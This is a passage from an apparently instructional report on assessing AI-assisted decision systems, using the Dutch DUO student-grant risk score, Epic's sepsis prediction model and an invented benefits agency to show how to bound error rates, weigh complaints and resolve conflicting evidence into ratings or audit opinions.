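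The lawyers' 98% was a share of court cases, so it can't be compared directly with any row of the table. The comparison also depends on the year. In 2014, about 28% of all grant holders had a migration background, European or not. By 2019, when the grant went mostly to vocational students, the figure among those students was 53%. The lawyers were right about the pattern, but comparing 98% with 28% overstates it for the later cases.

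The last two rows of the table are almost the same, which suggests that students with a non-European background weren't especially quick to object. They made most of the objections because they faced most of the accusations, and their objections succeeded as often as anyone else's. An assessor who examined only the objection procedure would have found no bias in it and could easily have reported that there was no problem.

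Algorithm Audit could not establish whether one group misused the grant more often than another. Its figures imply that, among the students visited in 2014, DUO found misuse by about 60% of those with a non-European background and 17% of the rest. However, DUO had not chosen these students at random, and it needed only to make misuse plausible, whereas students needed hard evidence to refute it. DUO's random samples were too small to answer the question.

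The education minister ended the use of the risk score in 2023, and the government apologised in March 2024. In November 2024 it decided to reverse all fines and repayments imposed since 2012, which affected about 10,000 people. Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks* reports that the government set aside €61 million for this after a court ruled that DUO had obtained evidence against one student unlawfully.

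In April 2026 the minister accepted that the state was liable for the harm as well. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), the minister offered each of those 10,000 people €2,000 plus interest. Another 12,000, who had a visit but no penalty, can each receive €500. The ministry expects this second scheme to run until 2030 and cost €80 million, about half of it for administration.

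### What 270 successful appeals show

DUO lost at least one in four of the court cases that students brought, but the error rate across all its decisions may differ. Likewise, the invented agency's 45% (270 of 600) is only the success rate of appeals. As in the earlier insurer example, the error rate across all denials could fall anywhere in a wide range because the other denials were not tested on appeal, but a short formula gives the exact limits of that range.

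Suppose for now that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. The appeals panel then found 270 wrong denials and 330 right ones, and nobody tested the other 9,360. If *q* is the share of those 9,360 that were wrong, the overall error rate is:

(270 + 9,360*q*) / 9,960

The rate is 2.7% (270/9,960) if none of the untested denials were wrong (*q* = 0) and 96.7% (9,630/9,960) if all of them were (*q* = 1). The appeals alone don't show where the rate falls between these limits. If *q* is 10%, for example, the rate is 12.1%. The tenants' group's 45% would be correct only if people who didn't appeal had been wrongly refused as often as people who did.

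The true *q* is probably well below 45%, though someone with an excellent case may never appeal because they have just lost a home or can't understand the letter.

The assumption about the panel's rulings is also doubtful, as two students' cases in Erasmus Magazine's report illustrate. "Zahra", who lived with her brother, won because one of the inspectors was on a work placement, which the court did not allow, so the ruling didn't settle where she lived. "Amir" said he lived with his aunt and uncle, but two neighbours told inspectors that only a couple and their young son lived there. He lost, even though one neighbour later explained that she had misunderstood because of the language barrier.

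The Dutch government's mass reversal is a larger example of the same problem. The government knew that some of the 10,000 people had cheated but reversed their penalties because of how DUO had obtained the evidence. Counting reversals as errors would give those decisions an error rate of 100%. If the assessor assumes nothing about what a ruling means, the benefits agency's error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The assessor should therefore read the panel's reasons and separate mistakes about the applicant's income from procedural faults and from cases where the applicant sent in a new document.

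The 270 reversals do put an upper limit on the share of the model's errors that caseworkers caught. Caseworkers overruled the model 40 times in the same period. If those 40 decisions and all the panel's reversals were right, the model made at least 310 wrong recommendations and caseworkers caught at most 13% of them. Any undiscovered errors among the 9,360 would lower that figure. If half the reversals depended on documents that the caseworkers never had, the limit rises to 40 in 175, or 23%. Either way, caseworkers missed far more of the known errors than they caught, which neither the logs nor three days of observation could have shown.

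### Why complaints give a distorted picture

People can't complain about an AI system if they don't know the agency used one. An applicant who believes that a caseworker made the decision will complain about the caseworker. Searching the agency's complaints for "algorithm" would therefore find very little, and the assessor would do better to search for what the system might get wrong, such as income from a second job. Many harms are also invisible in a single case. A student whom DUO investigated could not see which other students the inspectors had left alone.

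Some people give up on complaining because the channel is hard to find or use, and others because they are afraid. Zahra told the reporters that inspectors had questioned her employer, and that her manager then withdrew the promise of a contract. Other students who heard this might well have decided to pay without complaining. At the benefits agency, people who have to reapply every year might worry that a complaint will count against them next time, even if it wouldn't.

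An organised campaign can increase the number of complaints. If the tenants' group gives its members a template, the agency might receive 80 nearly identical letters in a week. The assessor shouldn't treat the shared wording as 80 independent descriptions of the problem, but the agency shouldn't dismiss the letters as a single complaint either, because they concern 80 different denials, each with its own file. The letters are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the group chose whom to contact.

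Applicants may be grateful for a quick, polite letter even if it wrongly refuses them, or furious about a correct refusal. DUO now asks every student it selects for a check how the contact with the inspectors and the check itself went, according to the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026). The answers should help DUO spot rude or careless inspectors, but they are much weaker evidence of whether DUO reached the right decision.

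### Panels, surveys and settlements

An organisation can obtain favourable accounts without asking anyone to lie. It might choose applicants for a panel from a list of people who once sent a thank-you card, or hold the meetings on weekday mornings, when many of the people it refuses are at work. Survey wording can also skew the answers. "How helpful was your caseworker's careful review?" assumes that the caseworker reviewed the case carefully, which is what the assessor is trying to establish.

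DUO's questioning of Amir's neighbours shows the harm a poor question can do. The inspectors asked whether a student lived at the address. Amir attended a vocational college and had three side jobs, and an expert on witness testimony told the reporters that not every student is easily recognised as one. The court was impressed that the two neighbours had independently given nearly identical statements. But the same question could have misled them both, and if it did, their agreement added very little.

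Settlements can remove the strongest cases from view. Suppose the benefits agency had quietly paid 150 of the 270 successful appellants before the panel ruled, on condition that they withdrew. The panel would then have overturned 120 of the remaining 450 denials, and the agency could have reported a success rate of 27% instead of 45%. If the settlements also required silence, the assessor couldn't learn about these cases from the applicants. The assessor should therefore ask for the number of withdrawn appeals, the payments that went with them and the standard settlement terms. (A settlement need not involve secrecy. Former students who accept the Dutch state's standard offer give up further claims for the harm, but the minister's letter mentions no duty to keep quiet.)

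Some organisations consult people and then do what they had already planned. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and point out that people can contribute a good deal to a system without gaining any say over it. A photograph of a well-attended workshop therefore does not show whether the participants influenced any decisions.

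In *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the "Human in the Loop"*, Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe five meetings on AI governance in Austin, Texas, with about 409 residents in total. They argue that the people closest to a harm often notice it first, but that institutions dismiss their accounts as anecdotal until the harm is widespread. This fairly describes what happened at DUO.

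Styles and colleagues also report that the residents' views went into published briefs, which informed the city's policy recommendations on AI. This is weak evidence that residents influenced the recommendations. People involved in the work wrote the essay, it doesn't identify a recommendation that changed because of what residents said, and people who attend meetings about AI are hardly a representative sample of the city's residents. A follow-up with 13 community organisations was still under way. An assessor could test the claim of influence by comparing drafts of the recommendations from before and after the meetings.

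In the Dutch compensation scheme, former students questioned whether DUO could handle their claims objectively. The minister kept DUO in charge, mainly because it was already processing the refunds, but set aside €4 million for independent legal help. A record like this one, which includes the students' objection and the minister's reasons for rejecting it, is more convincing than a consultation report that lists only the suggestions an organisation accepted.

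### Reaching people who never complained

The best remedy for the selection problem is a random sample of everyone the system affected. Suppose the benefits agency's assessor draws 200 of the 9,360 unappealed denials at random and has a specialist decide each case again. If 24 of them prove wrong, *q* is about 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 17%. Putting these figures into the formula gives an overall error rate of about 14%, and a range of roughly 10% to 19%. That is still fairly wide, but it is a great improvement on 2.7% to 96.7%. (It still takes the panel's rulings on the 600 appeals as correct.)

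The assessor should also contact the 200 people. A specialist working only from the file won't see a payslip that the upload page rejected, but the applicant may still have it. The assessor can ask people whether they understood the letter, knew that software had recommended the denial, and considered appealing. Those who reply may differ from those who don't, so the report should give the response rate. Telephone calls, translated letters and a small payment for people's time help to raise it.

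DUO put off random sampling and was left short of reliable data. Holstege and colleagues had data on 298,882 students but knew the outcome for only 3,179, whom DUO's staff had picked for review. DUO has selected students for checks at random since June 2023, but the ministry reported in June 2026 that a shortage of clean, reliable data was still an obstacle to validating a new selection model.

The assessor should draw the sample from the full list of denials, and someone other than the agency, such as a research firm or a local advice centre, should contact the people selected. The agency shouldn't learn who took part. Caseworkers who want to describe problems with the queue deserve the same protection. An advice centre can also suggest people whom letters won't reach, for example because they have lost their homes, but the assessor should keep their accounts separate from the random sample.

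When an agency reports no complaints about its AI system, the assessor has reason to check whether the complaints line works. A few test calls, like those state auditors made in New York, can show this. It is also worth asking lawyers, advice centres and the ombudsman what they have heard. Calling a few Dutch lawyers in 2021 might have revealed DUO's problem two years early.

The assessor should trace each complaint to its case record. One applicant might complain by telephone, through a councillor and through the tenants' group, which makes three entries but only one case. The record can confirm details such as when a payslip arrived, and it may show that the applicant has confused two letters. If the applicant has a genuine denial letter but the review log has no matching entry, the denial may never have gone through the queue.

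## How to resolve conflicts between the evidence

In the invented case, the assessor now has evidence of every kind, and some of it conflicts. The review policy, 10,000 sign-offs and the internal audit support the agency's statement that a caseworker reviews every recommended denial. The logged review times, a median of 14 seconds, count against that statement. They also don't match the four minutes per file that the assessor saw caseworkers spend.

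Before deciding which source to believe, the assessor should check whether the sources contradict each other. A conflict is *real* if the findings can't all be true, and *apparent* if they can because they concern different things. Findings may differ in the period they cover, the version of the system, the people or cases, the definition of what counts, or the part of the claim they bear on.

Evidence can seem to conflict when it bears on different parts of a claim, and this is easy to overlook. Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?*, studied software that plans retailers' orders. They checked separately whether a feature was present, whether it was ever triggered, whether it changed the plan, and whether the change helped. One control changed only 15 of 681 plans. A manager who said the control was in place and an analyst who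 said it rarely changed a plan would both have been right. Similarly, the agency's policy doesn't conflict with its 14-second reviews, since the policy shows that a rule exists and the review times bear on whether people follow it.

### One sepsis model and many scores

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies record software to many US hospitals, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. Researchers usually summarise the accuracy of such a model with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

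Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations.

Much of this apparent conflict came from different definitions of sepsis. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of the US public health agency and Medicare. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but thought its definition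 was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports that Epic itself objected to the researchers' choice of a low alert threshold, which suits a team that wants to check many patients. The threshold was within Epic's recommended range. It affects how many alerts go out, but not the AUROC of 0.63, which takes every possible threshold into account.

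Both sides also cited the same undisputed figure. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model had flagged 183 whom clinicians had not treated in time. The researchers thought this showed how little the model added, while Epic pointed out that staff might otherwise have missed these patients.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, returned to the same hospital with 77,582 hospitalisations and varied which of the model's predictions they counted:

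| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so it could look accurate by flagging patients whom doctors were already treating. Kamran and colleagues call this *label leakage*.

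Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because the model also has less data early in a hospital stay. The performance of a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51.

All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. A hospital that wants warnings before its staff suspect anything needs the score in the last row, where the model did no better than guessing. Averaging the highest and lowest scores would give 0.67, which isn't a useful measure of anything.

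### What has happened to the model since

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The model's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. It was still between 0.80 and 0.90 for predictions made before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis. False alarms were still common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients the model flagged did not develop sepsis.

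An apparent conflict soon arose over the model's two versions. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that researchers at Northwell Health pooled earlier studies of Epic's sepsis model and found an AUROC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. That is a fair answer for a hospital using the second version, but in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original, and the old results were the relevant ones for them.

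Even for the same version and patients, the AUROC depends on the unit of analysis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version at three hospitals in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score and 0.62 when they assessed each prediction during the stay separately. It fell to 0.53 when they simulated the common hospital practice of muting further alerts for eight hours after the first. The two lower figures are closer to what a nurse who receives alerts all day experiences.

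Evidence can also conflict because it covers different populations or periods. The first version of the Epic sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, reports that alerts jumped when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Studies from 2019 and 2020 could therefore disagree about the same hospital and both be correct.

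Even the standard definition of sepsis may not suit an assessment of whether a model warns clinicians early enough. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time under the widely used Sepsis-3 definition. A model that gave four hours' warning by that definition could therefore still alert clinicians three hours after they would, on average, have started antibiotics.

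An assessor can avoid much of this confusion by noting beside each finding its dates, system version, cases, definition and the part of the claim it addresses. At the benefits agency, these notes show that both figures could be right, because the 14-second figure covers all caseworkers over the whole period and the four-minute figure covers 12 caseworkers over three days.

### A table for finding conflicts

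An assessor with dozens of findings can easily miss a conflict between two of them. Health researchers have a method for this, the *triangulation protocol*. Farmer, Robinson and colleagues (2006), in *Developing and Implementing a Triangulation Protocol for Qualitative Health Research*, devised it because the literature kept urging researchers to triangulate without explaining how. O'Cathain and colleagues (2010), in *Three techniques for integrating data in mixed methods studies*, recommend it for studies that combine interviews with numerical data. An assessor could use it as follows:

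1. Analyse each body of evidence separately, and write its findings as short statements.
2. Merge the statements into one list, so that a finding from three sources has a single row.
3. Draw a table with a row for each finding and a column for each source.
4. Have at least two people independently compare the sources on each row, and mark each pair as agreement, partial agreement, silence or dissonance.
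5. Discuss any differences between the markers, then investigate every dissonance and every surprising silence.

*Partial agreement* means two sources complement each other. *Silence* means only one of them has anything on the point, and *dissonance* means they seem to contradict each other. O'Cathain and colleagues note that other techniques of this kind don't record silence. At the agency, the internal audit contains nothing on whether anyone read the files. This silence should surprise an assessor who has heard managers cite the audit as proof of careful review.

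Tonkin-Crine, Anthierens and colleagues, in *Discrepancies between qualitative and quantitative evaluation of randomised controlled trial results*, applied the protocol to a six-country trial that aimed to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for coughs. They had interviews and questionnaires from both GPs and patients, which made four data sets, or six pairs. Checking 39 findings against each pair required 234 comparisons. In 123 of these, only one data set had anything relevant, and in another 58 neither did. Only the remaining 53, less than a quarter, could show whether the data sets agreed.

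Three findings conflicted. In the questionnaires, patients who had received a particular blood test were less satisfied with their consultation, as were patients whose GPs had been offering it. In interviews, patients seemed happy with the test. But among patients who could have had the test, 87% of those interviewed had received it, compared with 38% in the trial as a whole. Satisfied patients may also have been more willing to be interviewed. For both reasons, the findings may not really conflict.

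The third dissonance was between GPs and patients. GPs thought a test result helped persuade patients to go without antibiotics, while many patients said they trusted the GP's decision with or without a test. Tonkin-Crine and colleagues concluded that GPs overestimated the need for a test. Patients are better placed than GPs to know what patients thought, although people sometimes misjudge what persuaded them.

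When an assessor finds a conflict between sources, it can help to take one question back and forth between them, which O'Cathain and colleagues call *following a thread*. In their example, researchers interviewed 22 people about when they seek medical help. Many talked about not wasting doctors' time, so the researchers expected people who thought others misused the service to seek help less often themselves. A survey of 911 people did not show this pattern. When the researchers reread the interviews, they noticed that people considered other patients' visits inappropriate but thought anxiety justified their own. The survey data supported this explanation, since people who felt more anxious about symptoms were more likely to seek help.

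### The auditor's duty to investigate

Under ISA 500, a financial auditor who finds that evidence from one source is inconsistent with evidence from another must decide what further work is needed to resolve the matter and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. The US standard, AS 1105, requires much the same. ISA 230 also requires auditors to document how they dealt with information that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant matter.

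Assessors can easily forget that resolving one conflict affects the rest of the audit. At the agency, finding that a sign-off shows only that someone clicked also weakens the internal audit and every management report that relied on sign-offs. The assessor then has to revisit conclusions that seemed settled weeks earlier.

These standards make investigation compulsory but don't explain how to tell which explanation is right.

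### Testing rival explanations

*Process tracing*, a method that political scientists use to explain single events, can help resolve conflicts between pieces of evidence. The researcher lists the rival explanations and asks how likely each finding would be if each explanation were true. A finding that all the explanations predict equally well doesn't help the researcher choose between them, however striking it is.

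Some findings mainly help to eliminate an explanation, while others mainly help to confirm one. If the 12 observed caseworkers are generally more careful than their colleagues, their logged reviews should last about four minutes all year. Passing this *hoop test* would not prove the explanation, but failing it would nearly rule it out. An email telling the 12 to "read everything properly while the assessor is here" would be a *smoking gun*, strong evidence that they took more care because they were being observed. Not finding such an email would mean little, because few people would put that instruction in writing.

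In the invented case, the assessor extracts the logs for the same 12 caseworkers. Their median review took four minutes on the three observed days and 14 seconds on other days. The gap is about the same when the assessor compares only simple applications (those with one job and no disputes). Over several weeks, the assessor then plants 60 test cases in the ordinary queue, each with an obviously wrong recommendation to deny. Caseworkers catch nine of the 60, or 15% (95% confidence interval about 8% to 26%).

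The table gives a rough probability of each finding under four explanations. The last column assumes that the explanations started out equally likely.

| Explanation | Longer reviews only on observed days | Same gap for simple cases | Few planted errors caught | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers read carefully only when someone watches | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 95% |
| They always read carefully, but usually on paper | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 1% |
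| These 12 are careful all year, unlike their colleagues | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4% |
| The observed days brought harder cases | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Under 1% |

To get the last column, the assessor multiplies the three numbers in each row and divides the result by the sum of the four products. For the top row, this is 0.32/0.337. The explanation that caseworkers read on paper gets 0.1 for the first finding because they might have switched to the screen for the visitor's benefit. The logs can't rule this out, but people who read every file carefully should have caught far more than nine obvious errors.

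The probabilities are guesses, and a manager is welcome to dispute them. The table shows which guesses affect the result. Even if the agency insists that reading on paper was initially ten times as likely as any other explanation, the explanation in the top row still has a probability of about 86%. But the table covers only the explanations someone thought to list, so it makes sense to ask the caseworkers for theirs before calculating.

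### When the usual rules of reliability mislead

Auditors' rules of thumb favour outside, direct and original evidence. They are sensible defaults, but each can fail, and following them here would have led to the wrong conclusion.

*Outside evidence.* For a hospital using the second version of Epic's sepsis model, outside researchers' pooled AUROC of 0.65 was a less accurate estimate than the developer's 0.83 to 0.86, because most of the pooled studies were of the first version. Under ISA 500, an independent source may be unreliable if it lacks knowledge of the subject.

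The assessor watched caseworkers spend four minutes on each file. This was direct evidence, but it was a less reliable guide to an ordinary day than a system log recorded months earlier, when nobody was watching them.

*Original evidence.* Suppose the agency's case system rebuilds each letter from the current template whenever someone opens it, instead of storing the letter that was sent. The "original" on file would contain this year's wording about the right to appeal. An applicant's blurry photograph of the letter would show what the agency actually sent.

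Each rule applies only where the reason for it holds. The reasons are that outsiders usually have less incentive to flatter the organisation, direct observation avoids relying on someone else's account, and an original has had fewer chances to change.

### Why a majority vote fails

Counting the sources for and against a claim can give the wrong answer, as it does for part three of the agency's claim, that caseworkers examine the cases. The policy, the sign-offs, the internal audit and the three days of observation all seem to support it, and only the review times count against it.

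The policy shouldn't have counted, since it doesn't show what anyone did. The sign-offs and the audit share a source, and the assessor's presence probably changed what the assessor saw. Teaching slides from the University of Sheffield on an adapted triangulation protocol tell researchers not to count how often a theme appears, which is good advice for assessors too.

Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, measured how much corrupted programs reduce the accuracy of a majority vote. Four programs labelled network traffic as harmless or as some type of attack, and Zhang made some of them report the same wrong label. The vote was right every time with no corrupted programs, about 71% of the time with one, about 30% with two, and never with three.

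Giving more weight to programs with a good record helped when only one was corrupt, but accuracy was only about 54% when two were corrupt and 7% when three were. A more sophisticated method estimated each program's reliability partly from how well it agreed with the others. When the same two programs stayed corrupt, this method could rate them as almost perfectly reliable because they always agreed with each other. An assessor makes the same mistake by trusting a briefed caseworker more because the caseworker's account matches the team leader's.

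Zhang got much better results from an independent check that the corrupted programs couldn't affect, which compared the raw traffic with known examples. A fixed rule that used this check to choose between the leading labels was right every time with up to two corrupted programs, and at least 80% of the time with three. But an independent check also needs to be verified, because when Zhang introduced errors into its reference data, the rule inherited them. With those errors and at most one corrupted program, treating the check as just another vote worked better.

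Zhang also asked small open-weight language models to weigh the conflicting reports. With three corrupted programs, no model was right more than 13% of the time. When the models adopted the false label, 95% of their written explanations cited the number of programs that agreed. Larger models may do better, but an assessor who gives a language model a file of conflicting evidence may well get a judgment that looks reasoned but is based on how many sources agree.

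### What survives of the agency's claim

The planted errors show how caseworkers handle obvious mistakes. To find out how many real mistakes get through, the assessor draws 150 denial letters at random from the printing contractor's list. Two specialists independently decide each case again, using only what was on file at the time. The assessor mixes in some approved applications so that the specialists can't assume every case was a denial. If the two disagree, a third decides.

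In the invented case, 12 of the 150 denials were wrong, or 8% (95% confidence interval about 4.6% to 13.5%). All 150 letters trace back to a sign-off in the log. In a test copy of the case system, the assessor tries to release a denial letter without a sign-off, and the system blocks it.

| Part of the claim | Finding | Evidence that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule exists | Supported | The policy, in force since before the launch |
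| The workflow enforces the rule | Supported, but only for a sign-off | The 150 letters and the failed attempt to bypass the queue |
| People follow the rule | Not supported for ordinary days | The logs for observed and other days; the planted errors |
| The review catches errors | Contradicted for most errors | Nine of 60 planted errors caught; 12 of 150 denials wrong |

Some reviewers may still read the files, despite the finding on part three. A median of 14 seconds leaves room for some long, careful reviews, and somebody caught those nine errors. The finding on part two is also limited, because 150 letters without an exception is consistent with up to about 2% of denials lacking a sign-off.

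The results for part four seem to conflict again. If 8% of the agency's 9,960 denials were wrong, caseworkers let about 800 errors through. They overruled the model 40 times. Even if they were right every time, they caught only about 5% of its errors (between 3% and 8%, given the uncertainty in the sample), compared with 15% of the planted errors.

The likely reason is that the assessor made the planted errors obvious, while the model's real errors are probably subtler. The 5% is also consistent with the appeals, which showed that caseworkers caught at most 13% if the panel's reversals were all correct. The exact rate is uncertain, but the review misses most errors by every estimate.

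The claim on the agency's website was about the caseworker's review, which changed 0.4% of the recommendations. A manager might point out that 92% of the denials were right, which is true and matters to applicants, but that accuracy is mostly due to the model. The agency could truthfully replace the claim with "a caseworker signs off recommended denials before we send the letter", although applicants would find this less reassuring.

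### When the conflict remains

Some conflicts cannot be resolved with the time or evidence available. In those cases, the assessor should narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, report both findings, and name the test that would decide between them. Xu and colleagues distinguish adverse evidence, which shows harm, from unresolved evidence, which has too few relevant cases or too little precision to show whether there was harm.

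Two studies of the second version of Epic's sepsis model produced different results. When Wong, Currey and colleagues assessed predictions one by one over a four-hour horizon at four health systems, they found an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.86. Tuttle and colleagues found 0.62 over an eight-hour horizon at hospitals in Boston. The four health systems had tuned the model to their own patients, whereas the Boston hospitals used it untuned. Clinicians at the four systems also saw the model's alerts, while those in Boston did not. An alert could have prompted clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would have made the model look more accurate. The two teams also measured organ failure and combined the hourly results differently.

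Any of these differences could explain the gap, and neither study can show how much each contributed. A hospital's assessor could report that the model discriminates well between patients but that the evidence on individual alerts is mixed. The assessor could then recommend running the tuned and untuned versions silently on the same patients and scoring them the same way. Such tests aren't always practical. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to test the old and new versions silently together, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

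The invented agency also has an unresolved conflict. Two caseworkers maintain that they print every file and read it at their desks. Their logged reviews take 14 seconds, like everyone else's, and the printer keeps no records. They caught two of the five planted errors that reached them, but five cases are far too few to support or refute their account.

The assessor therefore limits the finding on part three to the queue as a whole, and reports both the log entries and what the two caseworkers said. Planting another 30 errors in their queues would be the deciding test. Before the test, the assessor and the agency should agree on how to interpret the result. For example, catching 24 or more would support the caseworkers' account, catching eight or fewer would count against it, and anything in between would leave the question open.

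## From mixed evidence to a rating or an opinion

People who commission assessments often want a single result. In the invented case, the assessor has a finding for each of the four parts of the benefits agency's claim, but the agency's board asks for a grade it can compare with next year's. The assessor therefore scores five aspects of the denial review from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). The written rule, the block on unsigned letters and the completeness of the log each get a 4. Training gets a 3 because two caseworkers joined the queue before taking the course. The review's success in catching errors gets a 1.

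### Averages and weakest links

The mean of 4, 4, 4, 3 and 1 is 3.2, and the minimum is 1. A board that saw only the mean would think the review was working well, although caseworkers miss most of the model's errors. Averaging lets a high score on one aspect offset a low score on another, but a complete log doesn't help an applicant who was wrongly refused. Managers can also raise the mean by adding aspects on which they score well. Five more scores of 4 would bring it to 3.6 without any change in how caseworkers read a file.

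The minimum would alert the board, but it measures progress poorly because it would be 1 whether the other four scores were 4s or 1s. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, assessed five open-source AI projects and then recalculated the results as if a chosen group of security controls had been at full strength. A summed index of risk fell from 198 to 184 for one project and from 324 to 266 for another, but the risk from the worst attack technique stayed the same because it depended on controls outside the group. The sum is therefore more useful for deciding whether strengthening the controls is worthwhile, and the worst case for judging whether an attacker could still get in.

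Taking the minimum also gives a misleading rating when the lowest score is mistaken or concerns something minor. *MedSkillAudit* (2026) describes an automated audit of 75 "skills", add-ons for AI agents that do medical research. Some faults triggered a veto, which pushed the skill's score into the "Reject" range however good the rest of its design was. Human experts scored some of these skills much higher. The experts may have been too generous, but a veto still depends on the accuracy of the test that triggers it.

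Whether to use the minimum or the average of several scores depends on how the scored items work together. The minimum is the better guide when each step needs the one before. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) used language models to play four roles at a lender and scored how well each turned a US government risk framework into action. They took the minimum of four scores for whether the work reached someone with authority to act, since a well-prepared warning is useless if nobody is responsible for it. They averaged three scores for how well the framework fitted the system, but their main tables counted only a perfect average as a full fit, so one imperfect score ruled out a full fit, as it would have under the minimum.

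If the items are separate safeguards, neither their minimum nor their mean score is a suitable rating. Suppose caseworkers catch 5% of wrong denials and a second check catches 90% of the rest. Together they catch 90.5%, which the minimum (5%) and the mean (47.5%) both badly understate.

Some schemes combine a weighted average with minimum requirements. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) gives a released version of an AI agent between 0 and 7 "stripes". Language-model judges rate 40 capabilities, and the weighted average of their ratings determines how many stripes the agent can earn. Minimum requirements, called gates, can then hold it at a lower level. In a trial on 30 public agents, 18 had enough points for three stripes and one had enough for four, but none ended with more than two, because a third stripe requires evidence from running the agent and the researchers had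 not run the agents. Most ended with one stripe or none.

Lowering the safety gate's pass mark from 2 to 1 changed the final level of 13 agents, while random changes to the weights changed that of at most one. The researchers set the pass marks by their own judgement and have not yet checked them against actual harm. Anyone who receives a rating of this kind should therefore ask about the pass marks before disputing the weights.

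The assessor can avoid all this by reporting a separate conclusion for each part of the claim. This is the most informative option and usually the best. However, it makes agencies harder to compare, and a busy reader may simply count the favourable conclusions.

### The auditor's four opinions

Financial auditors can reach a single conclusion without arithmetic. They give an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fairly presented, and auditing standards allow four kinds. An *unmodified*, or clean, opinion means the auditor concluded that the accounts are fairly presented. The choice among the other three depends on what went wrong and how much of the accounts the problem affects.

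| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found that the accounts are wrong | Qualified | Adverse |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified | Disclaimer |

A problem is *material* if it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. According to IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), it is *pervasive* if, in the auditor's judgement, it is not confined to specific items, is confined but could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns a disclosure that is fundamental to readers' understanding. The international text, IRBA's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, has the same definition. The accountancy body CPA Ireland stresses in a summary that where to draw the line between material and pervasive is entirely up to the auditor's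 judgement.

IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* also provides for unmodified and modified conclusions in assurance other than financial audits.

If "reviews" means examining the case well enough to catch errors, the assessor would give an adverse opinion on the benefits agency's statement that "a caseworker reviews every recommended denial", because the failures occur throughout the queue. If they had all come from one small office, the assessor could have given a qualified opinion that the claim holds "except for" that office. If the agency had refused access to the logs, the staff and the case files, the assessor would have had to disclaim an opinion.

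The four opinions distinguish a false claim from one the reviewers could not verify, a difference that a score of 1 can easily blur. Their weakness is that they judge the claim rather than the system. If the agency changed its website to say that a caseworker signs off each denial, the same findings that led to an adverse opinion would lead to an unmodified one. Readers therefore need to check what the organisation claimed before relying on an unmodified opinion. Governance claims about AI also have no equivalent yet to the detailed reporting rules that companies follow when preparing their accounts.

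### A framework from Carnegie Mellon

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrowed from these opinions to design a complete assessment process for outside assessors. The process covers how an organisation built and runs an AI system, and what resulted.

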